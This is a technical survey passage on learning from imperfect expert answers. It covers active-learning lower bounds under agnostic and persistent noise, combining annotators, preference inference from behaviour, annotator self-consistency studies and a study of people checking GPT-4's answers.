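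Asking more questions cannot remove all of this error. Suppose two candidates, A and B, differ on a share 2α of the questions, and the expert sides with A on half of those and with B on the other half. Each candidate then disagrees with the expert on a share α, so either could be the target. Whatever the learner returns must differ from A or from B on at least a share α of the questions.

### How much choosing questions still saves

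As with coin-flip errors, no single answer can eliminate a candidate. The learner has to compare how often each candidate disagrees with the expert, which takes many answers.

Narrowing the search also becomes risky. A learner looking for a threshold on a line soon asks only about a short stretch of it. Once that stretch holds less than a fraction α of the questions, every answer there could be wrong. A known method still finds the threshold with about log(1/ε) answers, but it is guaranteed to work only when ε is more than 16 times α.

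Balcan and Hanneke give a general lower bound. If α is below 1/4 and at least 2ε, some cases require a number of questions of the order of

dα²/ε².

Here d measures how rich the family is. For yes/no questions, d is the largest number of items on which the candidates can produce every combination of answers.

The proof uses d items, which the learner sees repeatedly. One is common, and the expert always gives the same answer to it. The other d − 1 are rarer, and the expert's answers to them are nearly fair coin flips. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the expert gives the better answer to each rare item 58% of the time. To come within ε of the best candidate, the learner must identify the better answer for most of the rare items. Each one takes a number of answers proportional to (α/ε)², so the total number of answers grows in proportion to d(α/ε)².

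The table shows the formula for d = 10 and α = 0.1, next to the corresponding counts for a passive learner and for an expert who never errs. All the figures omit constants, and some also omit logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Formula | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic noise, learner chooses the questions | dα²/ε² | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Agnostic noise, passive learner | dα/ε² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
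| No errors, learner chooses from a rich set of queries | d log₂(1/ε) | 66 | 100 |

Choosing the questions saves a factor of 1/α, which is 10 here, however small ε becomes. Without errors, the advantage over a passive learner grows without limit as ε shrinks.

Balcan and Hanneke prove their bound for a richer query than a request for one label. The learner shows the expert a set of items and asks for one with a given label, such as a house among a hundred thumbnails. This helps greatly when the expert never errs. On the rare items in the proof, however, either label comes up nearly half the time. A learner that requested labels one by one would find a match after about 2.4 requests on average, so the richer query helps little more than two label requests would.

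Their own method comes close to the bound in two stages. First, it uses a modest number of queries, growing with d log(1/ε), to find a rough classifier with an error rate of at most about 10(α + ε). It then takes as many examples as a passive learner would need, about dα/ε², but asks the expert to point out only the rough classifier's mistakes among them. These mistakes make up a share of the examples proportional to α, which explains the second factor of α.

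For ordinary label requests, researchers long knew of such a saving only for certain families. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke et al., 2025) proved that every family benefits. The leading term in the number of labels is smaller than the passive count by a factor proportional to the best candidate's error rate. Earlier general bounds had an extra multiplier that could cancel the saving, such as the disagreement coefficient, which measures how widely the remaining good candidates disagree. The paper describes its method as adaptively isolating high-variance regions. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) also settles the passive count, up to constants, for every error rate of the best candidate.

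The formula also helps in deciding when to stop asking questions. If ε is about as large as α, dα²/ε² is only about d, so a learner that accepts roughly twice the best candidate's error may need few questions. Closing the remaining gap takes many more. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives a related limit for decision stumps, which classify an item by testing one feature against a threshold. To come within a factor of 1 + ε of the best stump's error, a learner needs at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² labels. With δ = 0.01, this is about 460 labels for a factor of 1.1 and 46,000 for a factor of 1.01, again up to a constant.

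If the expert's errors are systematic, closing the gap may not be worth the extra questions. Going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.001 takes a hundred times as many questions but lowers the guaranteed limit on disagreement with the target only from 21% to 20.1%. The learner mainly uses the extra questions to imitate the expert more precisely.

The lower bound, however, involves no systematic errors. In the example above, the expert's answers to every item meet the 0-1 condition with a margin of 1/6. The learner needs the 1,000 questions because the answers are weak, which it can overcome by asking enough questions.

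### Asking about many items at once

A learner may do better with queries about whole sets of items. *Active Classification with Few Queries under Misspecification* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) studies such queries for linear classifiers, with no assumption about how the examples are distributed. Asking for the labels of single items is inefficient in this setting, because some cases need a number of labels proportional to 1/ε even with two features and no errors.

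Earlier work had reduced this to a power of log(1/ε) by asking whether a set contains any example with a given label. Such queries stop working once the answers contain errors. If the expert mislabels 10% of items at random, a set of 50 items that should all be "no" will contain at least one mistaken "yes" 99.5% of the time. The learner would therefore get the answer "yes" for almost any large set.

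Kontonis and colleagues replace "any" with a threshold. In the simplest case, the learner asks whether at least a certain number of items in a set have a given label. It can find the count by varying the threshold. About 10% of the labels contradict its current classifier where the classifier is right, and about 90% do where it is wrong, so the learner can use the count to distinguish the two cases despite random errors.

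Under the 0-1 condition, about d³ log³(1/ε) of these queries are enough to bring the error down to the maximum error rate plus ε. The method runs in polynomial time. It works even if the expert always gives the same answer about the same item, because it averages over many items.

Agnostic noise removes this advantage. Kontonis and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least about 1/ε threshold queries to get within ε of the best candidate's error, even if each candidate labels only one item "yes". They derive this from a known lower bound on the communication two parties need to learn from data split between them. If a constant multiple of the best error is acceptable, about d log(1/ε) queries are again enough for any family of finite complexity, although the computation may take exponential time.

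*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) finds a similar pattern when the data follow a Gaussian distribution and the learner can make up its own examples. An efficient method reaches a constant multiple of the best error with about min(1/p, 1/ε) + d queries, up to logarithmic factors, where p is the share of examples in the smaller class. A learner that can only request labels for examples from a given pool cannot match this. Getting within ε of the best error with a linear classifier remains computationally hard even with made-up examples.

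Threshold queries are also a lot of work for the expert. A query about 1,000 photographs contains 1,000 atomic questions, and Kontonis and colleagues assume that the labeller counts the answers exactly, even if some of the labels are wrong. Such queries suit a large AI model or a database better than a person, who would have to look at every photograph.

### A limited budget of distortion

A compromise between chance errors and arbitrary ones is to assume that an adversary can distort the answers, but only by a limited total amount. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) also assume that the distortion fades over time. Their example is someone who is still discovering their own tastes while using a recommendation system.

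In each round, the learner offers two options and the user picks one. Each option is a point described by d numbers, and its value to the user, μ, has a single peak at the best option. The user prefers a to b in round t with probability

σ(μ(a) − μ(b) + cₜ),

where σ turns a difference in value into a probability, as the logistic function does in the Bradley–Terry model. The distortion cₜ may depend on the two options, on the true values and on everything that has happened so far. The only limit is

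|cₜ| ≤ C · t^(ρ−1),

for some constant C and some ρ between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, the largest allowed distortion falls from C in the first round to C/10 in round 100 and C/100 in round 10,000. With ρ = 1, it never fades. Over T rounds, the total is at most about T^ρ, up to a constant.

The RoSMID algorithm keeps a best guess and asks the user to choose between it and an option a short distance away in a random direction. The choice gives a rough estimate of the direction in which value rises, and the algorithm moves its guess a small step that way. The step size is proportional to 1/(d · T^max(1/2, ρ)), up to a logarithmic factor. More distortion therefore means smaller steps, so a few misleading answers can't move the guess far.

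Cheng and colleagues measure the result by *regret*, which adds up over all rounds how much more often than half the time the user would prefer the best option to those on offer. The regret of RoSMID is at most of the order of

d · max(√T, T^ρ),

up to logarithmic factors. No learner can guarantee a lower order, even if it knows ρ. Ordinary randomness in the user's choices already costs about √T, so a total distortion of that size adds nothing to the order of the bound. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100. With ρ = 0.75, the bound grows to 1,000 times d, and with ρ = 1 it is proportional to T, so the learner may never improve.

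The fading does not help much. The lower bound has the same order as bounds from other work in which the adversary can use its budget at any time. Cheng and colleagues treat this only as a hint that imperfect feedback is no easier to learn from than malicious feedback, because the other results concern somewhat different tasks. In simulations with five-dimensional options and 100,000 rounds, RoSMID's regret grew more slowly than T^ρ for every ρ in [0.5, 1), as the upper bound predicts.

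The budget limits how far the user misjudges values, not how many answers are wrong. If two options are equally good, a distortion of 0.1 in the difference between their values changes the user's probabilities of choosing them from 50–50 to about 52.5–47.5. Other researchers let the adversary reverse answers, which is more damaging.

Cheng and colleagues cite behavioural studies to support the assumption that errors fade, which is plausible for someone learning what music they like. It is less plausible for someone who labels photographs all day and may tire. An expert's confusion about warblers also won't fade unless somebody corrects it.

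The proof of the lower bound relies on an adversary hiding the user's preference from the learner. In a simplified version, the user reports values directly and either likes or dislikes a certain feature by a small amount. The adversary cancels the feature's effect on the reports in both cases, so the reports are the same and the learner can't tell whether the user likes or dislikes the feature. The adversary's budget allows this only when the effect is small. A systematic error can hide a large difference in the same way for as long as the error lasts.

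### Two worlds with the same answers

Suppose the learner wants to know whether two photographs of greenish warblers show the same species. The expert judges by general appearance and says "same" 95% of the time. The distribution of answers is the same whether the birds belong to the same species and the expert is usually right, or they belong to different species and the expert is usually wrong.

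By Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies the odds between the two worlds by the ratio of its probabilities in them. This ratio is 0.95/0.95 for "same" and 0.05/0.05 for "different". Both equal 1, so the odds never change.

Choosing questions more cleverly doesn't help if the expert's other answers are also the same in both worlds. The learner chooses each question based on the answers so far, so every sequence of questions and answers has the same probability in both worlds. Let q be the probability that the learner concludes "same". The learner is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first world and q in the second, and one of these is at least one half. No method can therefore guarantee an error probability below one half, however many questions it asks.

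An expert who gives weak evidence is a different matter. The table compares three experts, assuming that repeated answers are independent.

| Expert | Says "same" if the species match | Says "same" if they differ | What 1,000 answers reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely informed | 55% | 45% | The right answer, with about 99.9% probability |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | Nothing |
| Judging by appearance | 95% | 95% | Nothing |

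Repeating the question will eventually reveal the answer if the second and third columns differ, even slightly, but is useless if they are equal. The expert in the last row is the most dangerous, because such consistent answers look reliable.

The learner may still overcome the error by asking about other items. In the earlier example of the dolphin and the fish, correct answers about other pairs outweighed a bias on one pair. Other answers don't help with the warblers, because an expert who confuses two species will confuse them in every pair of photographs. The answers then describe a consistent grouping with one species too few, so checking for contradictions will not expose the mistake.

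### A proposed remedy that does not work as written

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper by Gaikwad (2025), applies a two-world argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's choices between pairs of outputs. In a share α of situations, the hard ones, the better action in one world is the worse action in the other. The expert picks the better action with probability ½ + b in the first world and ½ − b in the second, where b is a fixed bias.

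Gaikwad concludes that any learner must lose at least

(γ/4) · exp(−nα · 4b · atanh(2b))

in one of the worlds after n questions, where γ is the loss from following the wrong world's best policy. This minimum shrinks quickly as n grows, which suggests that patience could solve the problem.

With only two actions, as in the paper's own simulated environment, the learner cannot use the expert's answers to tell the two worlds apart. Suppose action 1 is better in the first world, and the expert picks it with probability ½ + b. In the second world, action 2 is better, but the expert picks it with probability only ½ − b, and so again picks action 1 with probability ½ + b. The answers therefore have the same distribution in both worlds. Gaikwad's formula is still a valid lower bound, but it is far too low. When the two worlds mirror each other, the loss in one of them is at least γ/2 however large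 n is.

The same problem undermines the proposed remedy. Gaikwad adds a "calibration oracle" that flags the hard situations, and has the learner take a majority vote on the expert's answers there. The paper's bound on the number of queries is

(1/(2αb²)) · ln(γ/r),

where r is the loss that the learner will accept. With α = 0.05 and b = 0.1, about 2,300 queries should reduce the loss to a tenth of γ. But the majority tends to favour action 1 in both worlds. The proof treats each recorded answer as having an average of ½ + b in one world and ½ − b in the other. That describes how often the expert is right, which the learner cannot observe without already knowing the better action.

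One repair is to assume that the expert picks the better action with probability ½ + b in both worlds. The expert's answers then differ between the worlds, and the majority vote works. But this expert is only weakly informative, so the repaired theorem is no longer about systematic error.

### What extra information can help

Knowing where the expert is unreliable is still useful, because the learner can ignore the answers there, abstain or consult someone else. But to work out the right answers, the learner must also know the direction of the error. If the expert usually says "same" about a particular pair of warblers, and a reliable source reports that the expert is usually wrong about that pair, the learner can infer that the right answer is "different", though the source has then in effect supplied the answer.

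A learner can often learn more by modeling what the expert knows. Suppose half of all experts judge warblers by appearance and say "same" 95% of the time, whatever the truth. The other half know the birds and are right 95% of the time. The learner starts by giving "same" and "different" equal probability for a pair. It then asks one expert about that pair many times, and about 95% of the replies are "same".

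A knowledgeable expert would give these replies only if the species match, while an expert who judges by appearance would give them in either case. The probability that the species match therefore approaches

1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3

and stays there. A learner that took the expert to be right 95% of the time would instead become nearly certain after a few replies.

Asking one question with a known answer can be more informative than repeating the original question many times. Chiffchaffs and willow warblers have different songs, so the learner might have photographs of two birds that someone has confirmed by ear to be different species. If the expert correctly says "different", the chance that the expert judges by appearance falls from 50% to 5%. Many replies of "same" about the original pair then raise the probability of a match towards 1/1.05, or about 95%. If the expert wrongly says "same",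 the chance of judging by appearance rises to 95%. The probability of a match then approaches only 1/1.95, or about 51%, so the learner should ask someone else.

Models of this kind can also allow for an expert who is still learning. Cheng and colleagues describe research on recommendation systems in which users do not know how much they will enjoy each option, so they choose using estimates that improve with experience. This gives the learner a reason to trust later choices more than earlier ones.

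All these inferences depend on the learner's assumption that there were two types of expert, in equal numbers, with known habits. If the learner had left out the experts who judge by appearance, the same replies would have made it confident without good reason.

### Why behaviour alone cannot supply the model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot work out such a model by watching the expert, however closely, when the target is what a person wants. They consider a learner that infers someone's reward function from behaviour, and they assume it already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not help.

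They describe a person in two parts. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. The *planner* p turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner must recover both parts from the behaviour p(R) alone.

Any reward function fits any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three extreme explanations that fit perfectly:

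- The person wants nothing and simply acts this way.
- The person wants exactly what they do and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and always chooses the worst action by their own standards.

When many explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The three extreme explanations are barely longer than that description, so they are among the simplest possible.

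Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. If we reverse the reward function in the true explanation, and change the planner so that it reverses any reward function before using it, the two reversals cancel. The behaviour is unchanged and the program is only slightly longer. This is the problem of the expert who reverses every answer, extended to everything a person does.

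The true explanation is probably longer than the extreme ones, because it has to specify each human bias in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons for this conjecture but do not prove it. The results about simplicity also depend on the programming language, because a language could be designed to make the true explanation the shortest. They therefore assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a reward function, are short.

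For any policy the learner adopts, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes that policy's shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The first three views of the expert's errors include such an assumption, that the right answer is at least as likely as any wrong one. This excludes an expert who wants the opposite of what they say.

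Such assumptions are needed more when learning what a person wants than when learning facts. A recording of a bird's song can show that the expert misidentified a warbler, but no comparable record can show that a person who chose cake over fruit really wanted the fruit, so someone has to decide which choices count as mistakes.

Some researchers build particular mistakes into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. If someone who wants to save money spends it every payday, a model that allows only random errors will wrongly conclude that they do not want to save.

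A detailed model can also be wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. They see promise in a method that starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically. That starting point is a normative assumption, so the learner's conclusions still depend on people being roughly rational.

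## Does asking again give a fresh answer?

Taking a majority vote over repeated answers to the same question works only if each answer has a new, independent chance of being right. It doesn't if the expert remembers their earlier reply or cannot tell two warbler species apart. These errors are *persistent*, so the learner can make progress only by asking a different question or a different person. Both remedies also require errors to be independent, either between questions or between people.

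### When a majority achieves nothing

An expert can get 20% of yes/no answers wrong in several ways:

| How the errors arise | Same answer when asked twice | Majority of very many repeats is wrong on |
|---|---|---|
| A 20% chance of a slip, every time and on every question | 68% | almost no questions |
| One fixed answer per question, wrong on 20% of questions | 100% | 20% of questions |
| 15% of questions wrong nine times in ten, the rest wrong 7.6% of the time | 85% | 15% of questions |

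A learner that asks each question once cannot tell these experts apart. The expert with fixed answers looks the most dependable when questions are repeated, even though its repeated answers add no information to the first.

The mixed pattern occurs in language models that stand in for an expert. In *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, whether various binary numbers were divisible by three, repeating each question 30 times. The model was wrong more than half the time on several numbers.

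Most theorems assume an expert with fixed answers. Each answer is randomly right or wrong, independently of the answers to other questions, and repeating a question always returns the same answer. *Optimal Clustering with Noisy Queries via Multi-Armed Bandit* (2022) states both assumptions. The fixed answer may be the result of a vote the learner has already taken, as Mazumdar and Saha suggest. It may also come from a source that several people share. *Query K-means Clustering and the Double Dixie Cup Problem* (2018) gives the example of online workers who all rely on the first Google search result. That paper also concedes that assuming independent answers is unrealistic, but does so to keep the analysis tractable.

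### Different questions in place of repeated ones

Suppose the learner has 26 photographs known to show seals and must decide whether a new photograph shows one too. It can pair the new photograph with each of the 26 and query the expert on whether the two animals belong together. Each pair is a new question with its own chance of error, so persistence does no harm. At η = 0.2, the majority-vote bound guarantees 99% confidence from these 26 answers, and an exact calculation shows that 13 would be enough.

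The method depends on errors being independent across pairs. If the new photograph is so blurred that the seal looks like a rock, the expert may reject all 26 pairs for the same reason, and the 26 answers then provide little more information than one.

Mazumdar and Saha show how a learner can start without any known members. Their learner has n items in k unknown groups, and works as follows:

1. It picks a small set of items and asks about every pair in it.
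2. It looks for a subset in which "yes" answers outnumber "no" answers by the widest margin. A large enough subset of this kind is very probably part of one true group, and becomes its core.
3. It compares each new item with many different members of each core, and adds the item to a group if the majority says "yes".
4. Items that fit nowhere go back into the small set, where new cores can form.

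The table compares the number of questions asked with the minimum any method needs, ignoring constants. *Recovering Unbalanced Communities in the Stochastic Block Model* (2022) supplies the last row, rewritten here for groups of equal size.

| Method | Questions | Size of group it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any method | nk/λ² | |
| Mazumdar and Saha, unlimited computation | nk log n/λ² | log n/λ² |
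| Mazumdar and Saha, efficient | nk² log n/λ⁴ | k log n/λ⁴ |
| *Recovering Unbalanced Communities in the Stochastic Block Model*, efficient | nk log² n/λ² + k⁴ log² n/λ⁴ | √n log² n/λ |

A learner with fresh answers could compare each item with one member of every group and repeat each question until the majority was reliable. That also takes about nk log n/λ² questions, so when groups are large, persistence hardly raises the number of questions. But with the constants in Mazumdar and Saha's proof, a million items and η = 0.2, a learner with persistent answers is guaranteed to recover only groups of about 3,700 members or more. Finding the cores quickly is also a problem, because a fast method for cores of the smallest size would solve the planted clique problem, which computer scientists believe has no fast solution.

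When groups are small, no learner may be able to place every item reliably. Suppose a learner has sorted everything except the dolphin, which belongs either with a lone whale or with a lone shark. Only two questions can help, whether the dolphin belongs with the whale and whether it belongs with the shark. At η = 0.2, both answers are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. In the remaining 32% they contradict each other and the learner has to guess. It therefore misplaces the dolphin 20% of the time, the same as with a single answer.

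### Sorting when each pair gets one answer

*Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies a learner that ranks n items and gets one fixed answer per pair, so asking again returns the same answer. The paper gives the example of a football league, which cannot replay a match until it is certain which team is better. Each answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + λ/2, and the learner looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers.

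Suppose a rival ranking orders d pairs differently from the true one. Braverman and Mossel show that it fits the answers at least as well as the truth with probability at most

exp(−dλ²/2).

This is the majority-vote bound with d different comparisons instead of d repeats. At η = 0.2, a ranking that moves one team past 26 others has at most a 1% chance of looking as good as the true one.

Neighbours in the ranking are harder to order, because swapping them changes the order of only one pair. If all pairs have the same error rate, results against other teams don't help, because every other team is better than both or worse than both. A ranking of 100 teams can be split into 50 separate pairs of neighbours. At η = 0.2, a learner that knew everything except the order within those pairs would still get about ten of them wrong, and would get all 50 right only about once in 70,000 attempts.

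Braverman and Mossel prove that a number of comparisons proportional to n log n is enough to find a best-fitting ranking. With high probability, every item in that ranking is within about log n places of its true position, and the average item is off by only a constant number of places. If the learner could repeat questions, n log n comparisons would be enough to find the exact order. Persistent errors therefore make the order of nearby items less accurate, but they don't increase the number of questions needed. When nearby items are almost equal in value, these mistakes are as harmless as those on close calls in the Bradley–Terry model.

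The learner has to choose its comparisons. In *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017), the learner receives N comparisons of randomly chosen pairs from n items. The bound on how far an item can be misplaced is proportional to (n²/N) · log n · log log n. To bring this near log n, N must be close to n². For 1,000 items, n² is a million comparisons, while n log n is about 7,000, ignoring constants.

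These theorems fit the first view, in which errors are independent coin flips, and also the second, because they allow the error rate to vary below a bound. Braverman and Mossel add that the answers need not be fully independent, as long as each keeps its minimum chance of being right whatever the other answers were. Their algorithm is slow when the expert is unreliable, because the exponent on n in its running time grows as 1/λ⁴. Hopkins and colleagues adapted the algorithm to sort examples before classifying them, and they name this slowness as its main limitation.

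### Learning a rule from fixed answers

Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez apply the same idea to rules about sequences. A *regular language* is a set of words that a finite automaton can recognise. The automaton reads a word letter by letter, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the word at the end. For example, two states are enough to recognise words with an even number of a's. The learner asks whether a word belongs to the language. Answers are wrong with an average probability η below one half, and asking about the same word again always gives the same answer.

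Because any single answer may be wrong for good, the learner compares the beginnings of words instead. Two beginnings lead to the same state exactly when every possible ending gives the same verdict for both. The learner attaches many endings to each and counts how often the two answers differ. If the true verdicts differ on a share d of the endings, and errors are independent with the same rate throughout, the answers differ with probability

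2η(1 − η) + dλ².

At an error rate of η = 0.1, the expert's answers for two beginnings disagree on 18% of endings if the beginnings lead to the same state, and on 50% if their correct verdicts differ on half of the endings. The number of endings needed to detect the difference grows as 1/(dλ²)², where d is the fraction of endings on which the correct verdicts differ and λ = 1 − 2η, so states that differ on only a few endings are hard to tell apart.

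For these, the learner relies on another kind of question. It submits a whole automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or names a word that it gets wrong. These replies must always be correct. Let n be the number of states and A the number of letters in the alphabet. Let ρ be the number of letters needed to reach the most remote state, L the length of the longest counterexample, and m the number of endings per comparison. The learner then submits about n automata and asks about

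A·n²·ρ + n·L + m·A·n·ρ

words, up to constants. For a fixed error rate and confidence, this is the same order as for a teacher who never errs.

A human who misjudges single words is unlikely to check a proposed rule perfectly. Chen and colleagues suggest using a driving simulator, which could search for journeys on which the rule fails. *CEDAR* (2026) uses their algorithm for agents that act in an environment. It stores the first answer about each word and gets its counterexamples by carrying out the proposed plan. When Chen and colleagues simulated a check that overlooked mistakes up to 10% of the time, the learner usually still succeeded in 80–95% of runs. Repeating the check up to four times brought success close to 100%, but only because the simulated oversights were independent, unlike the answers about words.

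In another test of the method, on 200 automata, GPT-4o answered the questions about words. When it answered directly, 15.6% of its answers were wrong, and the learner recovered 25% of the automata exactly, against 7% for Angluin's classic algorithm. Better prompts cut the error rate to 4.7%, and the learner then recovered 82%, against 54% for Angluin's. Going by the theorem, the learner should almost always succeed at both error rates. Limits on the number of questions may explain part of the shortfall. A more likely cause is that the proof treats errors on different words as independent, while a model that gets a rule wrong also gets many related words wrong.

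### Combining several people's answers

If one person's repeated answers add nothing, the learner can ask other people. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard model for combining several people's answers. It describes each person with a table of probabilities, which shows how often that person gives each possible answer when a particular answer is correct. One birdwatcher might call 40% of willow warblers chiffchaffs but recognise every chiffchaff, while another might guess for both species.

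The learner knows neither the right answers nor the tables, so it works out both in turn:

1. It takes the share of votes for each answer as a first estimate of the probability that the answer is right.
2. It estimates each person's table from these probabilities.
3. It recalculates the probabilities, giving more weight to people whose tables show them to be reliable.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

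For yes/no questions, if a person has the same error rate η whether the correct answer is yes or no, their answer has a weight of ln((1 − η)/η). One person with η = 0.1 has a weight of 2.20, while two people with η = 0.3 have a combined weight of 1.69. If those two both disagree with the first person, the model therefore chooses the first person's answer, even though a simple majority vote would choose the other.

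The model needs a lot of data because each person must answer enough questions to fill a table, which has 210 independent entries for the 15 species in the look-alike photographs. People must also answer overlapping sets of questions and be right often enough for the learner to tell which label is which. The model assumes that each person's table holds for all questions with the same right answer, so it cannot represent a photograph that is unusually hard for everyone.

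The most important assumption here is that people err independently of one another once the right answer is fixed. The model can then correct one person's bias, even that of an expert who violates the 0-1 condition, but not a bias that most people share. Suppose three of five people judge warblers by general appearance and always agree, while the other two know the birds. The first estimate favours the three, so their tables look nearly perfect. The two who are right look unreliable and lose weight, so the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than a simple vote would.

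### What correlation costs

Let r be the correlation between two people's errors on the same question. The share of wrong answers among m people then has variance

η(1 − η) · (1 + (m − 1)r)/m.

If the errors were independent, the variance of the fraction of wrong answers would be η(1 − η)/m. With correlated errors, m answers reduce the variance only as much as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones would, which is never more than 1/r.

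| Correlation r | 5 answers | 25 answers | 100 answers | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

At r = 0.2, 25 answers give about as much information as four independent ones, and no number of answers can give more than five independent ones would. Under a formula that assumes independence, the same 25 answers would look nearly conclusive.

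The variance doesn't determine whether the majority is right, though. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and different people's errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.2. A sixth of the questions could be traps that 60% of people get wrong, with an error rate of 12% on the rest. The majority of a large crowd is then wrong on every trap. Alternatively, about a third of the questions could have an error rate of 45% and the others 7%. The majority is then right on every question given enough answers, although the hard questions may need hundreds each. The traps belong to the fourth view, in which errors follow no probability law. The hard questions fit the second view and resemble the third, in which errors rise with difficulty.

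In the experiment with bird pairs, majorities of three were wrong more often than single workers. Hard questions alone would not normally produce this result, so traps are the more plausible explanation.

### How often people contradict themselves

Researchers rarely check whether an annotator would give the same answer twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, reported such a test.

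In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, which is what independent errors at η = 0.2 would produce. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. This difference supports the third view, although it could be due to chance with so few comparisons. The repeated comparisons also show that much of the noise in such judgements is fresh, so a second answer from the same person is useful. The test cannot detect mistakes that people repeat, because those count as agreement.

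Self-agreement also varies within a single task. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description* (2026), annotators marked errors in descriptions of film clips and later marked 90 of the descriptions again. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.19 for missing names to 0.66 for English-sounding wording, both in Italian. The first view assumes a single rate of fresh errors for all questions, which fits these results poorly.

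A second answer may differ from the first for reasons other than chance. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity twice. One annotator's first and second scores correlated at 0.58 and the other's at 0.42, but the two annotators' second scores correlated with each other at 0.68. They had probably become more careful or come to read the scale in the same way. If people change together like this, their later answers may be better than their earlier ones, but they are not independent of each other.

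Annotators can each be consistent and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight annotators judged how similar two AI-written responses were. They gave stable ratings when a pair came up again at least 12 items later, but their agreement with one another was modest, with coefficients from 0.33 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Asking one of them the same question again would measure that person's view more precisely, but it wouldn't bring that view closer to anyone else's. Some of the stability may be due to memory, since the repeats came within the same session.

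Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in people's ratings of chatbot responses and potentially harmful requests. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When people rated the harmfulness of two requests that differed only in wording, their scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 cases, and by more than 30 points in 17%.

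The more consistent half of the annotators also rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that these errors do not cancel out when a learner averages them, which would support the fourth view. But an annotator who gives nearly every request the maximum score will be consistent automatically, so the scale may produce part of the link between consistency and higher ratings. The data also don't show which half was closer to the truth.

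### When research reinforces a mistake

A learner might hope that an expert given time to investigate will give a better second answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this with people who checked the answers of an AI system that knew more than they did.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5. Their accuracy was 69%, significantly lower than the model's own 75%. Another group, who also read arguments the model had written for both answers, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also report in *Confirmation bias*, the longer first version of the paper, that the arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

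The main experiment had 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave their final probabilities. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

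Participants with the research questions were right on 73% of the questions and those without on 74%, a difference that was not significant. Copying GPT-4's answer every time would have done at least as well as either group, since GPT-4 was right on 75%.

Researching a question made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many treated a lack of contradicting evidence as confirmation. One wrote that the AI's answer had to be correct because nothing they had found disputed it. For the items that GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

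The final answers were not fresh, because they depended on what participants already believed. They were not independent across people either, since everyone had seen the same answer from the model. Both findings count against the first view and favour the fourth, at least for questions beyond the expert's knowledge. The experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from seeing the model's answer, because no group did the research without it.

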